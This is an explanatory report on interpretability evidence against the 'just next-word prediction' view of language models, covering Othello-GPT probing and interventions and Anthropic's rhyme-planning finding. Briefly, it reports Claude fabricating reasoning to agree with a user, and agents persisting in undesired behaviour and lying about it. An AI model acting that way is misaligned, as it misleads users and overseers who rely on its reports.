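# Findings from inside language models cited against "just next-word prediction"

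## What does "just next-word prediction" claim?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and produce their output through repeated next-word predictions. Many critics therefore say that they "just predict the next word", and conclude that they cannot think, understand, or change much in the world. In this report, "the reductive claim" means that description together with whatever the speaker uses the word "just" to deny.

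Since 2022, researchers and commentators have answered the "just next-word prediction" claim with evidence from inside the models, and they repeatedly cite two findings. *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) describes a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that the model kept an internal record of the board and used it to pick legal moves. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyme word before writing the line that ends in it. Whether either finding refutes the claim depends on what the claim means, and people mean different things by it.

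### From tokens to text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Most common English words get one token each, while other languages need more. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. "Next-word prediction" is shorthand for next-token prediction, and the difference rarely matters to the argument.

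In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin use the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their illustrative model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.8, if the text continues with "all", and about 2.5 if it continues with "that". An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make the correct token slightly more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than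 15 trillion tokens.

After pretraining alone, a model continues a prompt rather than answering it. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Three further stages of training address this. In instruction tuning, developers continue next-token training on a large set of instructions paired with suitable responses, but score the model only on the response tokens. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more probable and the other less. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a solution to a problem, such as one in mathematics, a program checks the result, and training makes correct solutions more likely. The reward in this last stage is for the whole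 answer, and there is no existing text whose next word the model has to match.

The method of generating text stays the same throughout. When someone types a question, software places it after the developer's standing instructions, splits all the text into tokens and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The network turns these lists into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. An agent that searches the web or calls a calculator works the same way, because its commands are also made of tokens.

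The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), argued that because of later training stages, today's assistants are no longer simply next-token predictors. A reader answered that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that tuning only shifts the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin agree with the reader about the mechanics, and their textbook describes both answering and training as "all just predicting tokens". But Piper has a point. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities no longer estimate how a text from the web would continue, so "prediction" has become an odd name for them. Her demonstration is weaker. She asked the old model GPT-2 a question about who was president in 1880, and it gave an invented history, but GPT-2 is both small and untuned, so the test doesn't show which caused the failure.

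### Looking inside

None of this explains how a network arrives at its probabilities. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the training objective specifies what task the model has to do but very little about how it does it. To find out, researchers have to examine the calculation itself. They can record every number in it and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain.

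The network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers produced by the layer before it. Attention layers also bring in information from earlier tokens, so the network can treat "bank" as a riverbank when "mud" and "fish" come shortly before it. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer and token position as it processes a text. They differ from text to text, while the weights stay fixed after training.

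A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict one fact from the model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations. A nonlinear probe can do more computation of its own, so when it succeeds, it is less clear whether the model or the probe computed the fact.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

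A restaurant kitchen roughly illustrates all four. An order slip passes from station to station, and each cook adds something to it. The stations are the layers, and the writing on the slip at each station is the activations. A probe is like a new employee who has learned to tell from the slip alone whether the guest eats meat. An intervention is like crossing out "no meat" halfway down the line and seeing whether a steak comes out. The intervention is necessary because the slip also carries information that no cook needs. For example, the handwriting shows which waiter took the order, but changing it wouldn't change the meal.

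The same gap exists in language models. Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, but the model uses it only if changing it changes the output. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a teaching page from an interpretability group, gives the example of a probe that might recover the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, even though the model probably doesn't use that number.

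Interventions can have drastic effects. Beckmann and Queloz describe a case in which Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing. When the researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

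### A counting table and a model of the situation

The simplest next-word predictor is a table of word-pair counts. *Basic (N-Gram) Language Models*, a set of course notes, shows part of one, drawn from 9,222 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant guide. In those sentences, "want" follows "i" 827 times, "eat" follows "i" 9 times and "to" never does. Dividing each count by the number of times "i" occurs gives a probability for the next word. N-gram models extend this method to runs of three, four or five words.

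Suppose a language model is given this story to continue: "Ana puts the key in the drawer. Ben moves it from the drawer to the jar. The key is now in the". A word-pair table returns whichever word most often follows "the" in its corpus, so it would return the same word if Ben had never touched the key. A predictor that tracks the situation represents the key's location in its activations. The second sentence changes that representation, and the prediction is "jar". If Ana then puts the key back, the representation and the prediction both change again. An internal representation of the state or rules of what a text describes is called a world model when the language model uses it to produce its output. Authors differ on how strict the definition should be.

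The right answer does not prove that a predictor is tracking anything. The rule "name the container mentioned last" also yields "jar" here. That rule fails if the second sentence reads "Ben moves it to the jar from the drawer", but a model with many such narrow, mostly right rules could answer correctly on many stories before anyone noticed that it was relying on them. This is the main reason to look inside the model.

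A literal table is not a plausible account of what a modern model contains. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word sequences. A text of 15 trillion words can contain at most 1.5 × 10¹³ of them, roughly one in twenty billion. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but prompts can be thousands of words long and hardly any long prompt has occurred before, so the model must be generalising somehow. Beckmann and Queloz reject what they call the deflationary view, but they describe a stronger form of it, in which the model relies on statistics of short word sequences or, at best, on a wider set of rules built on shallow correlations.

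### Five things the claim can mean

The phrase critics use most for language models is "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues about the risks of ever larger models. They defined a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and with no reference to meaning. They also denied that its text rests on "any model of the world". Tyler Austin Harper gave a well-known press version in The Atlantic in June 2025. In a sentence that The Argument quotes, he wrote that language models produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word.

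Sentences like these can carry at least five claims:

1. The model produces its output one token at a time.
2. Its inside holds only statistics of which words follow which.
3. It never looks beyond the next word.
4. It lacks meaning or understanding.
5. It therefore cannot do some important thing.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 forum post, divides the claim differently, into seven versions. It objects that critics who have lost the argument over one version can move to another without admitting it. One reader of Piper's article described the opposite error, having seen many people argue as if refuting the "stochastic parrot" view proved the most extreme forecasts about AI.

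Language models do produce their output one token at a time, and no experiment on a model's inside could count against that. Not much follows from it, since a novelist at a keyboard also produces one letter at a time. A 2025 essay in The Dispatch describes models as repeatedly predicting the next word, which is a fact about how they generate text. The essay also likens the result to the prefabricated phrases that George Orwell disliked, which is a judgement on the prose.

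The claim about word statistics is different, because it describes the inside of the model and can be false. If a probe reads off a state of affairs that no tally of word sequences records, and changing this state inside the model changes the output to match, then "only statistics of which words follow which" is wrong for that model on that task. The Othello experiments test for this. Such a model could still use word statistics, and Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that models also memorise fragments and learn n-gram statistics. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* goes too far when it declares that language models are not Markov chains, systems whose next step depends only on their present state. A model with a fixed maximum text length does fit that definition if the present state is the whole text in view. But the definition leaves open how the model gets from that text to its probabilities,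 which is what the dispute is about.

An experiment can also count against the idea that a model never looks beyond the next word, if the idea is about the model's internal calculation rather than its output. The model outputs one token per step, but its activations at that step might already represent a word due several tokens later and help to choose the words in between. Training could produce this because attention layers use activations from earlier positions, so when the model predicts a later word badly, the correction also adjusts what it computes earlier in the text. The rhyme experiments test whether something like this happens.

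Whether evidence from inside a model bears on meaning and understanding depends on how those terms are defined. Bender, Gebru and colleagues hold that language conveys a speaker's intent to a listener and that the training data contain only linguistic form. On that view, no reading of activations could supply what is missing. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of how things connect, which makes evidence from inside a model plainly relevant. Other writers make narrower or broader claims. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, cautions that models may appear to understand language without understanding it as humans do, and spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026) likewise denies that they think or reason as humans do. The science fiction author Ted Chiang starts from how a language model works and argues that it is not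 conscious, in a June 2026 Atlantic article summarised in Toohey's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (2026). Finding a game board in a model's activations with a probe does not bear on whether the model is conscious.

The last claim, about what models cannot do, is often the one that matters to the speaker. According to Piper, Harper has kept promoting his article as a rebuttal to the prediction that AI will soon transform employment. Evidence from inside a model can refute a premise of such an argument, for example that the model contains nothing except word counts. It cannot show that the model has the ability in question, which has to be tested by setting the task and looking at the result. AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as The Yale Review notes, and the judges did not need to inspect activations to assess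 them. A good internal record also doesn't guarantee a good performance. Li's team trained their Othello model to make legal moves, and it may be unable to tell which of them are good.

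## Who has cited these findings against the claim, and what did they say they show?

Li drew modest conclusions from the Othello work, but several people who later cited it drew stronger ones. Some retellings of the rhyme finding contradicted what Anthropic had published.

### Othello, from 2023

Li and his colleagues posted their paper in October 2022, and in January 2023 he explained it for a wider audience in The Gradient. He was responding to the view that a model trained to guess the next word can only memorise "surface statistics", by which he meant a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process behind the text. Some researchers had argued on philosophical or mathematical grounds that such a model could never learn meaning, and Li wanted a case small enough to check.

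He began with a parable, which he credits to his co-author Martin Wattenberg. Two friends play Othello indoors, calling out the square of each move and saying nothing else. A crow outside the window can hear them but can't see the board. After many games the crow starts calling out moves too, and almost all of them are legal. It might only have picked up superficial patterns, such as the fact that corner squares come up late in a game. One day the host finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, in a grid that matches the last game. The next time the friends play, the crow nudges a seed to reflect each move and looks over the grid before it calls. The visiting friend distracts the crow and rearranges some of the seeds, and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

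Finding the seeds stands for the probe, and rearranging them stands for the intervention. Li concluded that the crow relies on more than surface statistics, because it has a representation of the game that people can read and deliberately change. He added that the crow may be missing things, such as what makes a move good and what it means to play a game. He made "no comment on whether the crow 'understands' what it hears".

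Li's essay disputes the claim that a model contains only statistics about which words follow which, and does not address meaning or understanding. He was cautious even about word statistics, writing that the experiment gives "evidence supporting" the idea that these models develop world models and rely on them, and that researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model in real language models. The parable makes the finding look easier than it was. Anyone can see a grid of seeds, but Li's team had to train classifiers on the true board positions before they could read the board from the activations. This leaves open how much of the board information came from the classifiers rather than the model.

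A summary on the forum LessWrong, *Large language models learn to represent the world*, appeared the same month. Its title is a flat statement, but its author wasn't sure that the results justified the term "world model". The author also couldn't refute the objection that a probe might be able to reconstruct the board from any model that plays legally, because in most positions the list of legal moves reveals much of the board. In a later review of the post, the author was more confident, though not because of any new evidence. They cited the paper against the common remark that language models are "just pushing symbols around", and called it good evidence that even quite small networks can build internal models. They added that they hadn't particularly followed the literature and wouldn't know whether anyone had refuted the paper.

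*Against LLM reductionism*, a March 2023 essay that linked to the LessWrong summary, argued that developers do train these models mostly on next-token prediction, but that nobody knows whether this is how the models function. It therefore urged caution about predicting what language models will never be able to do, and about assuming that something cannot happen inside one. This position is easier to defend because it weakens the step from "it predicts words" to "it cannot do X" without asserting that any model can do X.

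Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who works on interpretability, was similarly restrained. He and two colleagues edited Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), an informal bulletin that includes a paragraph on the Othello work. Olah's team wrote that the debate over whether language models are "just doing statistical pattern matching" or "understand" had often been polarised and disconnected from specific hypotheses about what happens inside the models. They described the Othello results as evidence of an internal representation of the board, and as perhaps an example of how research on mechanisms can make such debates more productive, but they did not take a side. Elsewhere in the bulletin, they called the Othello work "perhaps the strongest evidence yet" for a separate, more technical idea, that networks represent features as directions in their activations.

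Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, cited the work on Othello-GPT in *Does AI Understand the World?*, a letter to his readers. He called it "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" rather than blindly parrot words, and wrote that he felt comfortable saying they understand the world to some extent. He also noted that the question is philosophical, because there is no widely agreed scientific test for understanding. He added that he and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, had agreed in a recent conversation that language models understand the world.

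Ng attacked the claim about word statistics and the claim about understanding together, and to do so he went further than Li in several places. He said the paper convincingly shows that the network discovered the board "and a specific set of rules" for placing pieces. But Li's team probed the network for the state of the board. They supplied the rules themselves, and Li listed working out the rules from the network as an open question. Ng also had "little doubt" that models trained on human text build world models. He supported this with a fact about behaviour, that a model tuned to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages.

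Ng used a philosophical argument to get from world models to understanding, a step Li had declined to take. In 1980 John Searle imagined a person in a room who translates Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding any of it, and argued that a computer is in the same position. Ng repeated the common reply that the person, the rulebook and the paper together might understand Chinese even if none of them does alone. The Othello experiment doesn't help decide whether that reply is right. Ng also reported that Hinton believes language models understand the world, but not whether the Othello experiment influenced him, so Hinton's belief isn't further evidence from inside a model.

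The general press also covered the finding. On his website, Li lists coverage in Scientific American, Nature's news pages and The Atlantic, which later published Harper's article. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* reported that a growing number of tests suggest that AI systems "develop internal models of the real world". Another Scientific American article said some researchers believe networks can construct "fleshed-out visions of the 3D reality" behind their training data, although its example, Othello-GPT, involves only a flat board of 64 squares. The Decoder's *Stochastic parrot or world model* presented the debate as a choice between surface statistics and internal representations, though a model could have some of each. In her newsletter, AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans, Melanie Mitchell described two Othello studies as "perhaps the most widely cited evidence"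 for world models in language models.

### The rhyme announcement and how the press retold it

On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on its methods for tracing what happens inside Claude. The rhyme experiment is in Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Most people probably learned of it from Anthropic's public summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), or from news stories written the same day.

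In the summary's example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that the model already represented possible rhymes before it began the second line, and that changing this representation changed the ending. They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Anthropic called the result "powerful evidence" that models trained to output one word at a time "may think on much longer horizons to do so".

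In that sentence, which is hedged with "may", Anthropic accepts that the model produces its output one token at a time and disputes only the idea that it never looks beyond the next word. A few lines earlier, Anthropic had put the same finding more boldly: "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". The only support it gave for this was from poetry, and the line in the example is seven words long. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it benefits when people think the model is sophisticated. But the same summary includes an unflattering finding, that Claude made up false reasoning to agree with a user. Anthropic also says there that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

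Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, mostly kept to the evidence in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (2025). He wrote that Claude learns to do "some longer-range planning", at least for certain kinds of tasks, and that the method only approximates the model and misses shifts in its attention. He went beyond the evidence only when he said the work had resolved several key questions about how Claude "and probably most other LLMs" work, since the rhyme experiment was on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

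Other journalists connected the finding directly to the reductive claim. In Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Billy Perrigo wrote that it contradicted a view common "in at least some quarters" that an AI model is only an advanced form of autocomplete. The journalist Mathew Ingram was about as cautious, writing that the analysis "suggests" there is more to a model like Claude than a giant autocomplete mechanism. Both readings are fair if "autocomplete" means a system that never looks past the next word, though Claude is still autocomplete in the sense that it writes by adding one word after another.

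Olah told Perrigo much the same thing his team had published two years earlier. He described a polarised debate, with people at one extreme who think models understand just as humans do and people at the other who see fancy autocomplete. He thought both were really asking how the models do what they do, but lacked good language for the question. He hoped interpretability would allow more specific claims and so reduce the polarisation. Much of the coverage that week instead used the finding to support one side.

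VentureBeat said that the research revealed "for the first time" how AI systems process information and make decisions, and that language models plan ahead when they write poetry. It quoted Joshua Batson, one of the paper's authors, as saying that this kind of planning is "probably happening all over the place". That was a guess about other tasks, not a result. Batson added that he would have guessed beforehand that the model thinks ahead in various contexts, and that the rhymes were the most compelling evidence so far. This seems slightly at odds with Anthropic's account, in which the team set out to show that the model did not plan, although a person could expect planning in general without expecting it in rhymes. Batson also cautioned that "understanding the representations the model uses doesn't tell us how it uses them".

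The Decoder's *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry* was less accurate. It reported that changing the target words makes the model produce "an entirely different poem", and called this "an indication of deliberate planning rather than simple word-by-word prediction". In the experiment Anthropic described, the first line stayed the same and Claude wrote a different second line. The Decoder added the word "deliberate", and its "rather than" treats planning and prediction as alternatives, when Anthropic's point was that a model can plan while it writes one word at a time.

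The futurist Matthew Griffin made the strongest version of this argument some weeks later, in *Anthropic read their AI's mind and it doesn't predict the next word* (2025). Under that headline he wrote that for years everyone had described AI systems as predicting the next word, "but they were wrong". In the body of the article he made the weaker claim that the rhymes suggest language models "don't always just predict one word after another". The headline is false as a description of how Claude writes, because Claude produced the line about the rabbit one token at a time, as it does all text.

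Emmanuel Ameisen, another author of the paper, discussed the finding on podcasts. The summary of his April 2025 appearance, TWIML AI's *Exploring the "Biology" of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen* (2025), lists planning in poetry among discoveries about "large language models", again without limiting this to the one model his team had tested. In September 2026 the publisher Tim O'Reilly interviewed Ameisen on his live show and wrote about the conversation in *What AI Can Teach Us About Being Human* (2026).

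### The arguments of 2026

Piper's column in The Argument uses no evidence from inside a model. She argued from the later stages of training and from what AI systems do. While drafting the column, she asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find and install an untuned model that would run on her laptop, which took less than five minutes. In another tab, the agent was modifying a video game for her. When the game crashed, she told it that a screenshot of the error message was on her desktop. It found the file, read the message and made a fix, and the game worked when she played again.

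Piper listed the abilities that such work takes, among them making judgement calls without supervision and noticing one's own mistakes. She found it "obtuse and dishonest" to deny that a system with these abilities is smart in any recognisably human sense. Her argument addresses the last and most practical part of the reductive claim, that the model cannot do some important thing. A working example is better evidence against that part than any probe, but hers doesn't show what is inside the model and covers only the tasks she tried. One reader thought she was exaggerating when she wrote that, for almost all computer tasks, the best way to predict Claude is to imagine a very smart and motivated human.

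Piper also made a weaker argument. She pointed out that a chatbot can write very surprising text on request, and asked how it could do this if it can only produce the most likely next token. But once someone has asked for surprising text, surprising text is the likely continuation, so a model that only estimates probabilities given the prompt could write it too.

Scott Alexander took up her case in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. In his view, critics confuse the process that shaped a model with what the model does as a result. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but a person working on a maths problem isn't thinking about sex, and a monk can choose celibacy. Alexander thinks the closest parallel to next-token training is predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it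 will sense next. The best way to predict how a tiger will look and sound a moment from now is to know things about tigers, such as that they pounce. He argued that next-token training likewise pushes a model towards whatever internal machinery predicts text well.

For evidence from inside a model, he cites a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, rather than the Othello or rhyme findings. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude uses a geometric calculation, where a critic might have expected a table of frequencies. The example is well chosen because predicting a line break is literally next-token prediction.

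Alexander is right that the training task doesn't settle what is inside a model, and this holds even if predictive coding turns out to be a poor theory of the brain. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't imply that it contains only word statistics. Nor does it imply that the model "doesn't really think", since on his account the same reasoning would rule out thought in people. But the failure of this argument doesn't show that models think. Alexander also wrote that the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours", and a study of line breaks is not enough evidence for that. He does allow that the algorithms in brains and models will differ, and that some of the differences may be important.

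*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a LessWrong post that cites Alexander, sorts the "stochastic parrot" argument into seven versions and gives each a status such as "ill", "dead" or "unkillable". It uses evidence from inside models mainly against two of them. Against the version that models lack the right kind of internal process for reasoning, it states, rather sweepingly, that interpretability "has killed many additional claims". Against the version that their competence is a brittle by-product of training, it says more cautiously that research on world models suggests at least some language models develop "partly coherent internal representations" of the subjects they reason about.

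The post also identifies two versions of the claim that no experiment could refute. In one, reasoning requires a participant whom others can hold to account for its claims. In the other, reasoning requires something no computation supplies, such as consciousness or a soul. Both belong with the claim that models lack meaning or understanding, and a finding about a board or a rhyme doesn't affect either.

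The author borrows the researcher Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for people who unite behind a phrase that they use in different senses. A critic who thinks language models are simple and a critic who thinks nobody can hold them responsible may both call them stochastic parrots, though different evidence would change their minds. The people who answer the critics also use "world model" in different senses. Li meant a readable and changeable record of 64 squares, Ng meant that models "figure out what the world really is like", and Alexander meant everything a person knows about tigers. Citing Li's result in support of the broader senses greatly overstates what it shows.

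### Why people bother to rebut it

Piper said she wrote the column because the reductive claim, if true, would be grounds to "breezily dismiss" both Silicon Valley's promises about AI and warnings that AI systems might act independently against human interests. She calls the claim "highbrow misinformation", a term she takes from Joseph Heath, who used it for statements about climate change that circulate among well-informed readers and are rarely technically false but always misleading. She also thinks people like the claim because it is reassuring.

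When someone warns that an AI agent might pursue an aim its developers never intended, the usual dismissal is that the agent only predicts the next word, and so has no aims and no means of pursuing them. The rhyme finding counts against part of this answer, since a model that picks "rabbit" in advance and writes towards it is doing something the sceptic had ruled out. The warning still needs its own evidence, because steering a line of verse towards its last word is very different from working against anyone's interests. Piper accepted this, writing that a person can give up the reductive claim and still conclude that AI will never develop the kind of will that could turn against people, or that it is time to start calling one's congressman.

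The researchers had a different practical interest. Li wrote in 2023 that it is difficult to align a model with human values without knowing whether it relies on surface statistics. Anthropic presented its 2025 work as a step towards checking whether a model's mechanisms are aligned with human values and whether the model deserves trust. Olah told Perrigo that he hoped such tools would eventually help determine whether models are safe and when they are lying. Engineers who want to correct a model need to know how it works, whichever side is right in the argument about parrots.

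*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* discusses seven versions of the claim. The one most relevant to the warnings is that language models have no goals of their own. The author considers this version weak, and refuted if critics mean it as a claim about observable facts. But the evidence against it comes from research on how models behave, including work in which agents with some freedom to set their own agendas persisted in undesired behaviour and lied about it.

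## Does a model trained only on Othello moves keep track of the board?

The model that Li's team trained does keep track of the board, and for most of a game it uses that record to choose its moves. The team's experiments left some doubt, because their probe might have computed the position itself instead of reading it from the model. In 2023 Neel Nanda and two colleagues removed most of that doubt by using a much simpler probe and labelling the squares differently.

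### Why the list of moves is not enough

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on a board of 64 squares. In the notation Li's team used, the letter gives the row and the number gives the column. Play starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, the four middle squares, and Black moves first. On each turn, a player puts a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie between it and another of the player's discs along a row, column or diagonal. Every enemy disc caught this way flips to the player's colour. A player with no such move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

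Suppose Black opens with E3. The white disc on E4 is then between black discs on E3 and E5, so it turns black. White answers with D3, which turns the black disc on D4 white because it is between white discs on D3 and D5. Black can then play C4, because D4, directly below it, is white and E4, the next square down, is black. If White had instead played F5, which is also legal, D4 would have stayed black and C4 would have been illegal.

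| Centre square | At the start | After E3 (Black) | After D3 (White) | After C4 (Black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | black | black | white | black |
| D5 | white | white | white | white |
| E4 | white | black | black | black |
| E5 | black | black | black | black |

Othello-GPT, as Li's team called the model, receives only the list "E3, D3". Whether C4 is legal next depends on the colours of D4 and E4, but neither square ever appears in a list of moves because both hold discs from the start. If C4 is played, D4 will have changed colour twice in three moves. To predict legal moves reliably, the model has to apply the flipping rule to each move in order, or find shortcuts that nearly always give the same answer.

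### Training and testing the model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random, so the games contain no strategy. The network has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier moves. Each layer computes 512 numbers for each move in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report that the network has 25.3 million weights, about one sixteen-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

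The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. The model started with random weights and was trained with ordinary next-token prediction. Nothing in the input indicates that there is a board, that there are two players, or that C4 lies below B4.

After training the model, Li and colleagues gave it partial games from a separate set and checked whether the move it rated most probable was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training.

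Othello has far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them all, and the team also tested for memorisation directly. They trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. That removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, yet the new copy chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. Different orders of play can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions may have occurred in training. But the model had received only moves, so it had no stored positions to look up.

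Later tests of the same model have found slightly more mistakes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran it on 1,000 new random games and counted 34 illegal choices in 58,992. Just after a player had passed, the rate was 1.33%, probably because the input does not mark passes. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability the model gives to illegal moves, rather than only checking its top choice. That total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% at move 58, near the end.

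The well-known results come from the version trained on random games. Li's team also trained a version on only about 140,000 championship games by human players, and it chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues cite later work in which a model trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after a different opening that led to the same board.

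### Reading the board from the activations

A high rate of legal moves doesn't show how the model produces them. Li and colleagues therefore trained 64 probes, one for each square, to predict from the model's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. They trained the probes on 80% of the positions and tested them on the rest. Always predicting "empty" would have been wrong about 47% of the time.

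Linear probes did poorly. Their lowest error rate was 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. (Probes on an untrained network beat the constant guess because even random weights pass on some information about which squares the players have used.) Nonlinear probes, each a small neural network with one hidden layer, did much better. On activations from the seventh layer, they were wrong about 1.7% of squares, or roughly one per board, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network.

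The nonlinear probes' error rate fell from 11.3% at the first layer to 1.7% at the seventh, then rose to 4.6% at the eighth. This fits a network that computes the board position in stages and needs less of that information by the time it outputs a move.

But these probes were nonlinear, so they may have computed part of the position themselves. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell recalled that the first paper had not impressed her, because nonlinear probes are "too powerful at learning patterns". If the activations were just a compressed list of moves, a strong enough nonlinear probe could unpack the list and calculate the colour of a square. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about the study.

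The comparison with the untrained network partly answers the objection. That network's activations also carry information about the moves, yet nonlinear probes still got a quarter of the squares wrong. But the comparison can't rule out the possibility that training made the list of moves much easier to read from the activations without turning it into a board. The probes also became more accurate with more hidden units, as one would expect if they were working out part of the board themselves.

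### Changing the board

Li's team then tested whether the model uses what the probes read. Suppose they want to turn the disc on E6 from white to black. They run the model on the moves so far and pause at the fourth layer, where the probe for E6 reads "white". They leave the probe alone and change the 512 activations for the latest move, a little at a time, in the direction that makes "black" a more likely reading. Each step is

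x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

where x is the activations, L is the penalty for the difference between the probe's reading and the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent again, but it adjusts the activations rather than the weights.

The researchers then let the model compute the next layer. That layer also uses activations from earlier moves, which they have not changed, so it partly restores the white disc. They therefore repeat the edit at every layer up to the eighth, and the model produces its move probabilities from the result.

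To score an edit, the team counted the legal moves on the edited board and took the same number of the model's top-ranked moves. They then counted the illegal moves among those and the legal moves missing from them. After the edits, the model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions. Its original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited boards. Each illegal move displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means at most about 6% of edits produced any mistake.

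Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach. The Gradient gives the example of a board with two disconnected groups of discs. With the edit, the model averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, compared with 2.59 without it. No list of moves leads to such a board, so the model can't have learned from its training games which moves usually follow one. The result also makes it less likely that the probe had merely unpacked a list of moves, because changing one list into another could never produce such a board.

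The team used the same edits to find which squares matter for a particular move, changing one disc at a time and measuring how far the probability of the move fell. In the model trained on random games, the discs with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal, namely the enemy discs in the line and the player's own disc at the far end. When a move caught discs along two lines, changing one line left the move legal, and the model still predicted it.

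These results are good evidence that the model uses a record of the board. But the edits relied on the same nonlinear probes, and gradient descent can push activations into states that the network would never reach by itself. A simpler probe and a simpler edit would be more convincing.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, supplied both. Wattenberg had also worked on the first paper, and the team used the same trained model. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe correctly classified 99.6% of squares at its best layer. When the labels were black, white and empty instead, linear probes never exceeded 75%, and nonlinear probes reached at most 98.7%.

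The disc on E5 in the opening above stays black throughout, but it is "mine" before Black plays E3, "yours" while White is choosing a reply, and "mine" again after White plays D3. The model predicts both players' moves in turn. Each player has to catch enemy discs between two of their own, so recording discs as "mine" or "yours" lets the model use the same rule on every turn.

If the model stores the board this way, a probe that classifies a disc as black or white must combine whether the disc belongs to the player about to move with whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1.

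A linear probe's weighted sum, am + bt + c, would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For a black disc, m and t are both +1 or both −1. The sums for these two cases add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive. For a white disc, one of them is +1 and the other is −1. Those two sums also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative. No weights can meet both conditions, but a nonlinear probe can multiply m by t.

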